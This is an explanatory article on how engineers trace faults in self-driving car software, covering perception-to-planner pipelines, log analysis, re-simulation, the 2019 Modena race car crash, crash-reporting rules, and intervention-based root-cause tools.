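# Finding out why a self-driving car's planner went wrong: explanations, logs and tests

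## What can go wrong between seeing an object and acting on it?

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes using data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). One part of the software, the planner, chooses the car's path and speed. Such cars occasionally brake on an empty road, stall at a junction or hit something, and people then have to work out which part of the system caused it, which is hard to tell from watching the car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test car at Tomov's company, Motional, that detected a cyclist and stopped, but only because a backup system braked. Its planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist.

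### One cyclist, from sensor to brake

In the older, modular design, the software is a line of separate programs that each do their own job and pass messages to the next. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) divides the line into perception, localisation, planning and control. Many systems also have a prediction stage between perception and planning.

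Suppose a cyclist is riding near the kerb forty metres ahead. Perception turns the camera images and laser returns into a list that records an object of class "cyclist" with its position and speed. The list also includes lanes and traffic signals. Localisation works out where the car is. Prediction forecasts where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths, such as straight on or out around a parked van, each with a probability.

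The planner uses all this to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed or a time for each point. Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, score each one, and output the one with the highest score. The controller then converts the trajectory into steering and pedal commands.

A backup safety system can sit beside this line, with rules separate from the planner's and the ability to override it, for example by emergency braking. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a related experimental system, a small network that reads a planner's internal outputs, estimates whether the trajectory will end in a collision, and stops the car if the risk is high. In a simulator of dangerous traffic scenes, it cut the collision rate of a well-known research planner, UniAD, from 63.9% to 23.7%. In the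 runs that make up the difference, an onlooker would have seen the car brake in time for a hazard that the same planner hit when it ran without the network.

Shaw and colleagues point out that a single test scenario can run each module hundreds or thousands of times, and that every output changes what the sensors pick up next. If the car brakes slightly late in one cycle, the cyclist is nearer in the next, and perception, prediction and planner all face a more difficult situation. The original error may have happened several seconds before anything looks wrong from outside the car.

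### When the stages merge

*Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) notes that a modular design lets engineers trace an error to the stage where it began, but also lets errors pass to later stages and accumulate. End-to-end systems respond to this problem by using one learned model to map sensor data directly to a trajectory or to controls. Developers train the whole model to drive well.

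*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 survey, describes a newer type of model that joins a network for images and text to a part that outputs driving actions. These vision-language-action (VLA) models can produce written reasoning as well as a trajectory. Some do both in one network, and others divide the work between two systems.

Merging the stages into a single network removes the messages between them. With a modular car, an engineer can open the object list and check for a cyclist. In a single network, the same information may be spread across thousands of numbers, none of which stands for "cyclist". Shaw and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their survey partly because many debugging methods need access to internal modules. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) claims that end-to-end models without language offer no principled way to inspect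 their reasoning. However, that paper is arguing for adding language, and the sentences a model prints beside its trajectory did not necessarily produce that trajectory.

UniAD and its relatives fall in between. Their developers train them as a whole, but they still output object boxes and forecasts. If a cyclist is missing from those outputs, an engineer cannot conclude that the network held no information about one. Xiong and colleagues gave one version of their monitor only the planner's tokens, the bundles of numbers it computes just before its final outputs. Across four planners, this monitor ranked collisions with *undetected* objects above safe driving about as well as it did collisions with detected ones. At a strict limit on false alarms, it caught fewer of the collisions with undetected objects (12.5% to 51.7%, against 56.7% to 65.8%), so the signal was weaker for those objects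 but still present.

### Nine faults that can look alike

Any of these faults could make the car hit the cyclist or stop for no reason that anyone on board can see.

| Fault | What happens inside the system |
|---|---|
| Missed object | Perception leaves the cyclist out of its list. |
| Wrong class | Perception lists her as something else, and the later stages treat her accordingly. |
| Wrong forecast | The list is right, but prediction has her riding straight on when she is about to swerve. |
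| Lost detection | Perception detects her, and the entry never reaches the planner. |
| No good candidate | The planner has the right information and draws up no trajectory that leaves her room. |
| Bad scoring | A good trajectory is in the batch, and a worse one gets the higher score. |
| Control error | The planner picks a good trajectory and the car fails to follow it. |
| Backup override | The backup system brakes, rightly or wrongly, whatever the planner chose. |
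| Wrong remote advice | A person at a distant desk gives the car a wrong answer, and the car acts on it. |

Counts by Xiong and colleagues suggest that planners often detect an object and still plan a collision with it, at least in the case of research planners. They ran four end-to-end planners on nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, and sorted the plans that counted as collisions. In roughly 71% to 85% of these, the planner had detected the object and the fault lay in forecasting or planning. In 10.6% to 20.7%, it had not detected the object. No planner was steering a car, and a plan counted as a collision if it came within one metre of a road user.

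Whether an error counts as a missed object or a wrong class depends on the scoring rule. The released version of GenAD, one of the four, labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars. Xiong and colleagues accepted any vehicle label as a detection. If they had required the correct class, GenAD's share of undetected objects would have been 32.4%. A wrong label can change how a car drives. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the 3 of a 35-mph sign, and a Tesla read the sign as 85 and sped up. The car had detected the sign, but a passenger who hadn't noticed the sticker would not have known why the car was accelerating.

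A system can also drop a detection between stages by design. UniAD passes on only the objects it tracks from frame to frame, so the position of an untracked object never reaches the later modules.

A planner can choose a bad trajectory because it never generated a good one or because it scored a good one too low, and these faults need different repairs. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Re-scoring can't recover a trajectory that is missing from the batch, and acceptable trajectories can be hard to generate. In one stopping scene, moving the requested endpoint five centimetres sideways reduced the benchmark score from 100 to zero. When Rao and colleagues tried to fix this with larger batches on six planners, the best available trajectory improved but the one the scorer picked got worse.

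*Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the reason with a simple model. One of K candidate trajectories is the best, and each of the others is worse by a fixed amount γ. The scorer makes errors, so it picks the best trajectory with some probability P, and the expected loss is γ(1 − P). P falls as K grows, because each added candidate is another one the scorer might overrate. For example, with invented numbers, if each worse trajectory independently has a 1-in-100 chance of outranking the best one, the scorer picks the best about 91% of the time from ten candidates and about 37% of the time from a hundred. So an engineer who mistakes a scoring fault for a lack of candidates, and adds more, can make the car drive worse.

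Control errors are easy to mistake for perception errors. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports simulated crashes in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, hit walls, poles and benches. The car's steering had begun to wobble, the wobble grew, and the car drifted out of its lane. Perception also did not consistently detect the objects, so the crashes could be blamed on perception alone. To separate such faults, *MoDitector* (2025) measures control error as the gap between the planned and the actual movement. It checks the planner's trajectory against the objects that the earlier stages reported, whether or not those reports were true, so an object that never reached the planner does not count against it.

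The backup system can cause errors as well as prevent them. If it is too sensitive, it will cause phantom braking, which is braking for something that isn't there or isn't a hazard, even when perception and the planner work well. Making it less sensitive reduces false alarms but can leave many real dangers undetected. Even when the best monitor by Xiong and colleagues was set to allow one false alarm every two minutes, it caught only 33.6% to 54.0% of the dangerous episodes in the recorded drives.

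The last fault on the list is a wrong answer from a human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

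### Cause, correlation and blame

As a working definition, something is a cause if the car would have acted differently had that one thing been different. An intervention tests this by changing the one thing and observing whether the behaviour changes. The thing can be an object in the road, a message between two programs or a sentence of a model's reasoning. In a clear example shown by Atakishiyev and colleagues, researchers erased a pedestrian from a camera image and left the rest of the scene alone, and the driving model's output changed from "Stop" to "Go", so the pedestrian was the reason for the stop.

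Watching a car drive can show that an object and an action are correlated, but not that the object caused the action. Suppose a cyclist is nearby in most of a car's hard stops. Cyclists and hard stops are both common at junctions, so the car might brake there even with no cyclist in sight. To find out whether the cyclist causes the braking, testers have to repeat the situation without the cyclist, on a track or in simulation.

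If the planner and the backup system would each have stopped the car, switching off only one in the test doesn't change the outcome, and a hasty engineer might conclude that neither mattered. The engineer has to switch off both and then restore them one at a time. The test also tends to find several causes for one event. Steadier steering would have kept Apollo from hitting the wall, and detecting the wall in time might have too. Algorithms that search for causes automate this kind of trial, but someone still has to decide which changes are worth trying.

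Blame is a separate matter, because it depends on what someone ought to have done. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", a thought experiment in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl, Molly, who is crossing the road alone, with no witnesses. In a survey of 296 people about the case, 94% said that the software should have stopped the car at the scene. That is a standard for the car to meet, but it doesn't help an engineer identify which component failed. Molly's step off the kerb passes the test for a cause, since there would have been no collision had she waited, but it does not follow that she is to blame. Responsibility can also lie outside the software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks when a company with documented proof that its cars break road rules should take them off the road, a question that findings about perception or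 planning cannot answer.

### Three words for explanations

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method that played no part in the decision. A typical example is a heat map that marks which parts of a camera image most influenced a model's output. Calling an explanation post hoc doesn't imply that it is right or wrong.

A faithful explanation names what produced the decision, so changing what it names should change the behaviour. Tomov claims that Motional's own method is "causally faithful" in this sense. The method's final stage acts only on named situations such as "Close to Cyclist".

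A plausible explanation is one that sounds right. "Stopping for the cyclist" is plausible whenever a stopped car has a cyclist in front of it, even if the car braked for another reason. An explanation can be both plausible and faithful to the actual cause, but someone in the driver's seat can easily judge only whether it is plausible. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that language models can produce explanations that sound authoritative but are incorrect.

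### Who needs to know, and how soon

A safety driver, the trained person in a test vehicle who watches the system and takes over when needed, has only seconds to act. MIT News gives the example of a car that brakes inexplicably and blocks the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle. The driver has no time then to diagnose the fault. In an experiment by Huang and Pitts that Atakishiyev and colleagues cite, people who got four seconds' warning reacted faster than people who got seven, but took over less well. It helps if the safety driver already has a sound mental model, a working idea of how the car decides and when it will fail.

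An engineer has days, perhaps weeks, to find and repair the faulty part. Shaw and colleagues divide this work into locating the fault, explaining how it led to the failure, and repairing it. If a plausible explanation identifies the wrong component, the engineer wastes effort repairing a part that was working.

Investigations take months or years. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that the NTSB's detailed report on the Austin incidents would take one to two years. Regulators also have to check whether a repair worked. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to fix how they behaved around school buses. Eleven months later, the US road safety regulator opened a query into 2,895 of its vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents had happened after the date when Waymo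 said every affected car had the new software, which prompted the query. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The regulator is still trying to find out what caused the incidents that followed the repair.

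## What does a log show, and what does it leave out?

An engineer who wants to know why a test car braked starts with the log, the car's time-stamped record of sensor data, messages between components, and commands. A full log has the raw camera images, radar returns and laser points, then the output of each stage: the object list, the predicted paths, the trajectory the planner chose and sometimes the candidates it rejected. It also has the steering, throttle and brake commands, the safety driver's steering and pedal inputs, and the software version. The version matters because developers keep changing the code, and an engineer who replays an event on newer software may be examining a planner that no longer has the fault.

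What developers choose to record limits which faults they can find later. If a log has only the trajectory the planner chose, they can't tell from it whether the planner failed to generate good candidates or scored them badly. In *Interpreting Autonomous Driving Corner Cases*, Sun, Shao and colleagues built a tool for reading Apollo's logs. They exported the car's position, speed and pedal use, every detected object, its predicted path, the planned trajectory, and a label that Apollo's planner gives each object ("ignore", "caution" or "normal"). They left out the results of the planner's internal algorithms because the mathematics would have made the tool too hard to read, so its users can see what the planner chose but not how it chose.

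### A parked van in six rows

In this invented example, a test car driving at 30 km/h brakes hard as it approaches a van parked partly in its lane. The log has these six rows among thousands of others.

| Time (s) | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | Perception | Object 41: van, stationary, 30 m ahead |
| 10.05 | Prediction | Object 41: will stay where it is |
| 10.10 | Planner | Chosen trajectory: proceed at 30 km/h |
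| 10.12 | Backup safety system | Request: brake hard |
| 10.14 | Command selector | Executed: request from backup safety system |
| 10.20 | Brakes | Pressure rising |

Only the row at 10.14 shows who or what braked, because it records which component's command the car carried out. The planner's row shows that the planner had chosen to drive on, which contradicts the obvious explanation from the first and last rows alone, that the car detected the van and braked for it. But the planner's row doesn't show what braked, since the safety driver may have pressed the pedal or the controller may have failed to follow the trajectory. The backup system's request doesn't settle this either, because the driver could have braked at the same moment.

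That row does not show why the backup system braked. It might have reacted to the van or to a radar reflection from a manhole cover. The order of the rows also depends on the clocks being accurate. If the backup system's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast, its request came before the planner's trajectory, even though it appears later in the log.

The log also doesn't show whether the planner took the van into account. The planner would output "proceed at 30 km/h" if it had measured the gap beside the van and found it wide enough, but also if it had ignored the van. The perception row shows only that the software detected the van. A label like Apollo's "caution" is better evidence because the planner produces it, but the trajectory might have been the same without the labelled object. To find out, an engineer has to delete object 41 and run the planner again.

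### From a complaint to a line of code

Triage often begins with someone's impression, such as a safety driver's note that the car "braked for no reason". An engineer finds that moment in the log and checks each stage's output until one looks wrong. The event then goes to the team responsible for that stage.

*Debugging Autonomous Driving Systems Using Serialized Software Components* (Minnerup, Lenz and colleagues, 2016) traces one complaint from a project with Audi. The people who ran the combined software in the car noticed that the car was driving less smoothly than usual. They sent the log files to the planning team, which plotted the acceleration computed by the planner against the acceleration measured in the car. At one point the two should have been close, but they weren't. The planner's messages for that moment showed that it had started from a wrong value for the car's current acceleration.

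The team then loaded a copy of the planner, saved just before that moment, and stepped through the code. They found that a function that should have returned a value between two others had returned one outside that range. They corrected the function and ran the saved copy again, and the wrong value no longer appeared.

The original complaint was about comfort, and a rough ride could just as well have come from the controller or the brakes. This diagnosis is convincing because the team repeated the run with only one function changed. In some other cases, the saved copies showed that the planner had worked correctly, so the engineers knew to look elsewhere.

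### Playing the event again

Most teams have relied on recordings of sensor data and messages, which they can use in two ways. Applied Intuition, which sells a tool for the purpose, explains both in *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021). In its example, a car approaches the end of a traffic jam too fast and the safety driver brakes, causing a disengagement (a switch from automated to manual driving).

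In open-loop replay, the engineer feeds the recorded sensor data into the perception and localisation software and compares the output with labels added by hand. If perception missed the stopped cars, the comparison will show it, and the engineer can try an improved version on the same data. However, the recording is fixed, so even if the planner now commands braking, the next camera image still comes from wherever the real car went. Replay therefore can't show whether the car would have stopped in time without the driver.

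In re-simulation, a simulated car acts on the planner's decisions. The tool first runs perception on the recorded sensor data to extract the objects, and the planner and controller then drive the simulated car among them. Once this car leaves the recorded path, a vehicle that was 20 metres ahead of the real car may be 15 metres ahead of the simulated one, so the tool has to recalculate the objects' positions relative to the simulated car. Pass-or-fail rules score the drive. In the traffic-jam example, the simulated car caused a collision, so the safety driver had been right to brake. The engineer can then change the planner and run the event again, or add a pedestrian, rain or a faulty sensor.

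Either method can fail to reproduce the fault. In re-simulation, recorded road users don't react to the simulated car. If it brakes harder than the real car did, the vehicle behind may drive into it, even though a human driver would have tried to avoid the collision. Applied Intuition's tool can replace a recorded road user with an artificial one whose behaviour the engineer edits, but the result then depends on a guess about what the real road user would have done.

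Timing is another problem, because even a few milliseconds' difference made the fault disappear in the case that Minnerup and colleagues traced. The order in which messages arrive can change a planner's output, and that order depends partly on the operating system. Random numbers in the software can also change the output. If the recorder lost a message, or started after the planner had stored some fact, the replayed planner begins in a different state and may drift further from the original. Applied Intuition warns that software on less powerful cloud computers can fall behind the simulation, react late and produce a different result on every run.

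Minnerup and colleagues dealt with this by saving the planner's whole internal state just before a calculation cycle. An engineer can then start at the faulty moment without replaying what led up to it. In a seven-minute simulation of parking manoeuvres, the saved states took up 10 megabytes, compared with 812 megabytes for the recorded inputs. But if a programmer adds a variable to the planner and forgets to add it to the saving routine, the restored copy can behave differently from the original without any error message.

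Applied Intuition recommends checking a re-simulation by running it on parts of the log without a disengagement and confirming that the simulated car stays close to the recorded path. A close match is evidence that the re-simulation is accurate for ordinary driving, but it is weaker evidence for the seconds before a disengagement, which are often unusual.

### The crash at Modena

Researchers rarely publish a detailed account of how driving software caused a crash. Betz, Heilmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, published one about their own race car, which hit a barrier at Modena, Italy, in May 2019. The only comparable account they found was of a low-speed collision between two university cars in a 2007 competition.

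A method from a team at the Technical University of Munich has six steps. Investigators describe the vehicle, explain its software and how the parts communicate, and set out the event in order. They then explain each software failure, including why the safety systems didn't help, discuss how to prevent it, and outline future improvements. The team found that describing the racetrack was important, because otherwise they would have concentrated on the software and missed how it interacted with the track.

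The car weighed 1,160 kg and could reach 220 km/h. Its planner calculated speeds from a limit on tyre grip. Tyres share their grip between cornering and braking, so the planner kept each trajectory within this rule:

(|s| / S)ᵇ + (|f| / F)ᵇ ≤ 1

Here s is the sideways acceleration, f is the acceleration or braking along the road, and S and F are the largest values the engineers allow for each. The exponent b sets how quickly cornering uses up the allowance for braking. At Modena the team set both S and F to 13.5 m/s². A human driver had achieved much higher values, so these limits seemed to leave a margin.

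For each lap of the qualifying session, the engineers multiplied both limits by a scale factor. They planned 0.8 for the first lap, to warm the tyres and brakes, then 0.9, then 0.925 for the timed lap, and 0.8 again for the cool-down lap. The first three laps went well. At the first corner of the fourth, the car ran wide, left the track and hit the tyre barrier at about 60 km/h. The crash destroyed nearly the whole left side of the car, but nobody was inside.

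The race car crashed just after its planner had switched to its most cautious setting. The logs survived the crash, and the team used them to rule out simple causes such as a broken sensor or a wrong signal. They traced the crash to the part of the planner that calculates speed.

The team wanted the factor to drop from 0.925 to 0.8 at the start line. The software made the change at the last point of its map, which the engineers assumed was the same place. At Modena, the map ended about 170 metres further on, much closer to the first corner. They had not noticed because the car always stopped before the pit entry and not after the start line. So on the fourth lap, the car was still going at a speed that suited the higher limit when the lower one took effect.

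The planner commanded braking at first, but as the car turned into the corner, cornering used up more and more of the allowance. Suppose b is 2 and the corner requires a sideways acceleration of 10.8 m/s². With a factor of 0.925, both limits are about 12.5 m/s², and the rule still permits braking at up to about 6.3 m/s². With a factor of 0.8, both limits are exactly 10.8 m/s², and the rule permits no braking.

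In the real event, the planner stopped commanding braking at about 100 km/h, whereas on the previous lap it had slowed the car to 65 km/h. It had wrongly calculated that the tyres had no grip left for braking. The car entered the corner too fast for its tyres and slid off its path. According to the team's analysis, the switch had come only a few metres too late.

As a fallback, the planner also sent the controller an emergency trajectory at every step, which followed the same path but braked to a standstill. This failed for two reasons. First, the emergency trajectory had no braking left either. At an earlier event in Spain, the team had applied the scale factor to the emergency limit as a quick fix for a different problem, and had not followed it up. Second, the controller switched to the emergency trajectory too late. One trigger was a sideways error of 3 metres, which the car reached just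 before the middle of the corner. By then it could not have stopped even with the full limit.

Betz and colleagues call the speed calculation the root cause, but several things had to go wrong together. The car would probably have made the corner if the factor had changed at the start line, or if the software had blocked a change that left too little room for braking. The team took both precautions afterwards. They also gave the emergency trajectory the full limit again and cut its trigger from 3 metres to 1.5.

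The evidence for this diagnosis is strong, though it comes from the people who wrote the software. They had the code, the logs and a previous lap through the same corner for comparison. They do not describe repeating the lap with only the switching point changed, which would have tested that cause directly. The track was dry, but the paper's abstract gives a vaguer cause, "a minor change in environmental influences", which could suggest rain or a slippery surface.

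### Putting the logs side by side

Betz and colleagues wanted tools that could explain a software fault without anyone having to search through gigabytes of data. Sun and colleagues' tool attempts this by putting the records of five Apollo modules, from localisation to control, on one timeline. A user scans a chart of speed, braking and steering for anything odd, then views the scene in 3D and opens any module's panel for that moment.

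In one recorded drive, the car braked while crossing a junction. At timestamp 28, it predicted an odd path turning left for another road user that was going straight on. Braking increased slightly at 33, the planned trajectory shifted right, away from the other road user, at 34, and braking increased strongly at 35. Sun and colleagues attribute the braking to the wrong forecast. The sequence is consistent with that explanation, but they did not rerun the planner with a different forecast, so they have shown only a correlation.

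Experts who tried the tool noticed that the other road user's recorded speed was unusually high for a junction. They said that if the speed was correct, prediction needed to be more cautious, and if it was wrong, perception needed fixing. The log could not show whether the speed was correct, because its only figure for it came from perception.

The tool also ranks objects by "importance", using their distance, size and risk of collision. This ranking comes from the tool's own formula, so a high rank doesn't mean the planner gave the object any weight. In a second case, the car braked and steered on a quiet, straight road as a pedestrian approached. The pedestrian's importance rose as she came closer, but the formula would produce that rise whether or not the car braked because of her.

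The experts rated the tool after a tutorial, a demonstration and free use, all within a 90-minute workshop. Its five views together scored an average of 20.5 out of 25 for accuracy and 19.67 for efficiency. One expert asked for map information, which the tool lacked. The paper does not give the number of raters, and they seem to have been the people who advised on the design. The scores show that the experts liked the tool, but not that it helps people find the right cause. To test that, Sun and colleagues would have had to give the tool's users events with known faults and compare their answers with those of people using ordinary logs.

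### What companies report

People outside a company rarely see its logs and have to rely on what it reports. Betz and colleagues describe two kinds of report that companies testing in California were filing in 2019. One was the collision report, a three-page form covering the weather, the lighting, the road surface and the car's movement. It gave a good overview of what had happened but didn't show which part of the software had failed.

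Annual disengagement reports also gave causes. Betz and colleagues cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of the reports for 2015 and 2016, in which system failures accounted for 52% of disengagements. The largest category among these was "software discrepancy", at 25%, followed by perception at 11.6% and motion planning that was not ready at 10.9%. A software discrepancy could be in any module, so the largest category is also the least informative. The figures are a decade old and rest on each company's own judgement of the cause. Betz and colleagues argue that companies do not want to discuss their software problems in public. They propose new categories that identify the module at fault, and fill them in for the Modena crash as an example.

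The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which runs for three years from April 2025. A crash counts if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back just before impact. Companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and companies must report many lesser crashes monthly. Monthly reports aren't required for driver-assistance systems, which need a person to watch the road throughout.

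The order requires companies to report the information they have, but it does not set a standard for what a car must record. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page with data up to 15 May 2026, warns that recording ability varies widely between manufacturers. A company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies must pass on new information they receive about the more serious crashes, but they don't have to look for it. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Without the narrative, outsiders have little evidence for telling a perception fault from a planning fault.

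In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (May 2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form for now, and it is planning a rule to write the order into regulation. The agency chose not to require reports of near misses, or of automatic interventions that prevent an impact, partly because these would add to the companies' workload. Motional's stop for the cyclist would therefore not have to appear in the federal data.

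## How do tests show which component was at fault?

To test whether a component contributed to a violation, an engineer can intervene on it by rerunning the event in simulation, replacing that component's output with a correct version and leaving the rest of the software unchanged. A violation can be a collision, a broken traffic rule or a car that never reaches its destination. If the violation disappears, the original output was one of its causes. In the junction example from Apollo's logs, nobody reran the planner with a correct forecast to check whether the wrong one had caused the braking.

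The replacement can also be an earlier version of the component. If the car hits a cyclist when running this month's prediction software but not last month's, the fault is probably related to what the developers changed in between.

### Three reruns of one collision

In this invented example, a simulated car hits a cyclist who swerves around a parked van. According to the log, perception detected her, prediction forecast that she would ride straight on, and the planner chose to overtake without slowing. The engineer makes three reruns and restores the original software after each one.

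1. She replaces perception's object list with the simulator's own record of where everything is. The car still hits the cyclist.
2. She replaces the forecast with the path that the cyclist will really take. The planner slows the car down, and it stays behind her.
3. She replaces the planner's trajectory with one she has drawn up herself, which slows down behind the cyclist. Again there is no collision.

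The fault was in prediction. The second rerun is the better test of the planner, because it gave the planner a correct forecast and the planner then drove safely. The third rerun doesn't show that the planner was also at fault. It used a trajectory that avoids the cyclist, which would have prevented the collision even if perception had missed her completely, so it shows only that the collision was avoidable.

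The second rerun alone would not have shown that prediction was at fault. A forecast copied from the simulator also contains the cyclist's true position, so it can hide a perception error. The engineer can blame prediction only because the car had still hit the cyclist in the earlier rerun with correct perception.

She also has to repeat each run, because driving software doesn't behave identically every time. If the unchanged software hits the cyclist in only six runs out of ten, a single safe run after she replaces a component could easily be luck, but ten safe runs in a row would be hard to explain as luck.

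### When two things are wrong

Now suppose that the controller may also be braking too late. The results of the reruns depend on how the two faults combine.

| What caused the collision | Correct forecast only | Correct control only | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast alone | No collision | Collision | No collision |
| Late braking alone | Collision | No collision | No collision |
| Two faults, either of which is enough | Collision | Collision | No collision |
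| Two faults that do harm only together | No collision | No collision | No collision |

When two components are faulty and either fault is enough to cause the failure, replacing only one of them doesn't help. For example, if the planner and the backup system would each have stopped the car unnecessarily, the car still stops after one is replaced. If the failure happens only when both faults are present, replacing either component prevents it. An engineer who stops at the first replacement that works will repair that component and miss the fault in the other, because the car now passes the test.

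Making both single replacements is enough to tell these four cases apart. But if neither prevents the collision, the cause could also lie elsewhere, so she has to correct both components together to confirm the double fault. The number of combinations grows with the number of suspected components. Five components have 32 combinations of original and corrected outputs, which is manageable, but the hundreds of messages in a short drive have far too many to test them all, so automated tools need some way to search them.

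### Swapping in perfect components

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, automated the reruns for Apollo. The simulator has the true position of the car, the true positions of other road users and their future paths, so it can supply perfect localisation, perception and prediction. For perfect control, the tool moves the simulated car exactly along the planner's trajectory.

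Nobody has a perfect planner to swap in, and Wan and colleagues point out that anyone who had one would not need to debug the old one. The tool therefore tests the planner by elimination, giving it perfect inputs and perfect control. If the violation still happens, the tool attributes it to the planner. If not, the tool replaces perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, in that order, until one replacement prevents the violation.

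The tool then picks one output message for the developer to examine. Each component produces 600 to 1,200 of these in a test lasting one or two minutes. If the planner is at fault, the tool checks its trajectories against the driving rules and returns the first one that breaks a rule. For any other component, it looks for the last moment at which switching to correct outputs would still have prevented the violation. It does this by repeatedly halving the stretch of the test it searches, which takes about ten reruns for a thousand outputs. No two runs are identical, so it matches moments between runs by the car's position, speed and acceleration.

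To test the tool on real bugs, the team searched 9,711 accepted code changes and turned six fixes back into failing tests, then added two faults from earlier research. In all eight cases, the tool named the right component and a message affected by the bug, taking between 2 and 17 minutes for each. An experienced researcher on the team would commonly need half a day or a day to understand one recording. However, seven of the eight bugs were in the planner, so a tool that always answered "planner" would have named the right component in those seven cases.

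A second test used faults that the team had planted, and it gives more evidence about the other components. The tool again identified the right component every time. It also found the right message for every fault except one of the five in control, where it picked a message less than a second away from the faulty one. The perfect score for localisation is based on a single fault.

The large share of planner bugs may be typical of this software. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research as showing that most bugs occur in planning. Such counts include only bugs that developers had noticed, in software that is now more than six years old.

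The tool assumes that only one component is at fault. Wan and colleagues defend this by noting that Waymo's cars have driven up to 18,000 miles between disengagements. If a particular bug has less than a 1-in-18,000 chance of appearing in any given mile, the chance of two such bugs appearing in the same mile is less than 1 in 324 million. But this calculation requires the two faults to be independent, and it doesn't cover weaknesses that do harm only in combination, which can go unnoticed for a long time. The Munich team's race car had had a weakened emergency trajectory since an earlier event, but this mattered only when the speed calculation also failed.

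### Several faults inside perception

Perception failures are hard to trace to a single module because the modules merge and check one another's results. In one version of Autoware, camera and lidar data pass through ten modules. *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding several faulty modules at once.

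The method starts at the points where branches merge. It replaces the output of one branch with the correct objects. If the merged result becomes correct, it searches that branch and drops the others; otherwise, it drops that branch and keeps the others. Within a single branch, it corrects the first half of the modules and checks whether the failure persists, which would mean that the second half contains a fault. It then checks the output of the first half separately, because a fault in the second half could otherwise hide one in the first. This handles the case in the third row of the table, where either fault alone is enough to cause the failure.

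Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven groups of real Autoware faults, reproduced in a simulator. On average it found 95% of the faulty modules (its recall), and 96% of the modules it named were faulty (its precision). When they ran Wan and colleagues' tool on the same faults, its precision was 89% and its recall was 56%. With several planted faults in the same run, that tool's recall was 43%, compared with 90% for the new method.

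A tool that names only one module can find at most half of the faults when there are two, so the 43% is roughly what we would expect from assuming a single cause. In fairness, Wan and colleagues designed the older tool for whole components, and competing researchers ran the comparison.

The new method's score depends on how its answers are marked. Often more than one repair would have restored detection, and Wang and colleagues compared each answer with the closest acceptable repair. When they used a stricter scheme that expected every module from every acceptable repair, the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 97% to 78% for the camera-and-lidar version of Autoware and from 90% to 67% for the default lidar version. The method is good at finding one complete repair but less good at listing everything that was wrong.

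Wang and colleagues leave aside failures that need two faults together and say they haven't come across any in this setting, but some of their own cases look like such failures. In one, Autoware missed a cyclist next to a car. A neural network had failed to recognise the cyclist, and a module on another branch had merged the cyclist and the car into one object. If correcting either branch would have let Autoware detect the cyclist, as their marking scheme assumes, then the failure needed both faults.

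They also took a real car running Autoware through a small community and recorded two failures. It missed a pedestrian about 13 metres ahead, standing very close to a parked car, and a traffic cone 10 metres ahead. Correcting the output of the module that groups laser points into objects made the pedestrian appear. The cone appeared after they corrected two modules, a detector and a filter that checks its results. In both tests, they checked whether the object appeared in perception's output, not whether the car then drove differently.

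Another case shows how elimination can prove the obvious diagnosis wrong. A simulated car stopped at the foot of a ramp and stayed there, as if perception had mistaken the slope for an obstacle. The method ruled out the part of perception that recognises objects. Further analysis showed that the planner was reading both perception's final object list and the unfiltered laser points, and the points from the ramp looked like an obstacle. Autoware's developers confirmed the fault.

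### Changing the street, then the settings

The tools described so far replace messages, but *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) first changes the car's surroundings. It replays an accident in simulation and searches for the smallest change to other vehicles, people, traffic lights or weather that prevents it. This identifies the object that triggered the accident and also produces a very similar drive without an accident.

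The tool then compares the messages in the two drives. Small differences are normal, so it looks for the moment when the differences in each channel suddenly grow, and works back from the controller to the component where this happened first. Finally, it restores the original surroundings and searches that component's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The car has to drive as it did originally until shortly before the accident; otherwise the search could prevent every collision by keeping the car parked.

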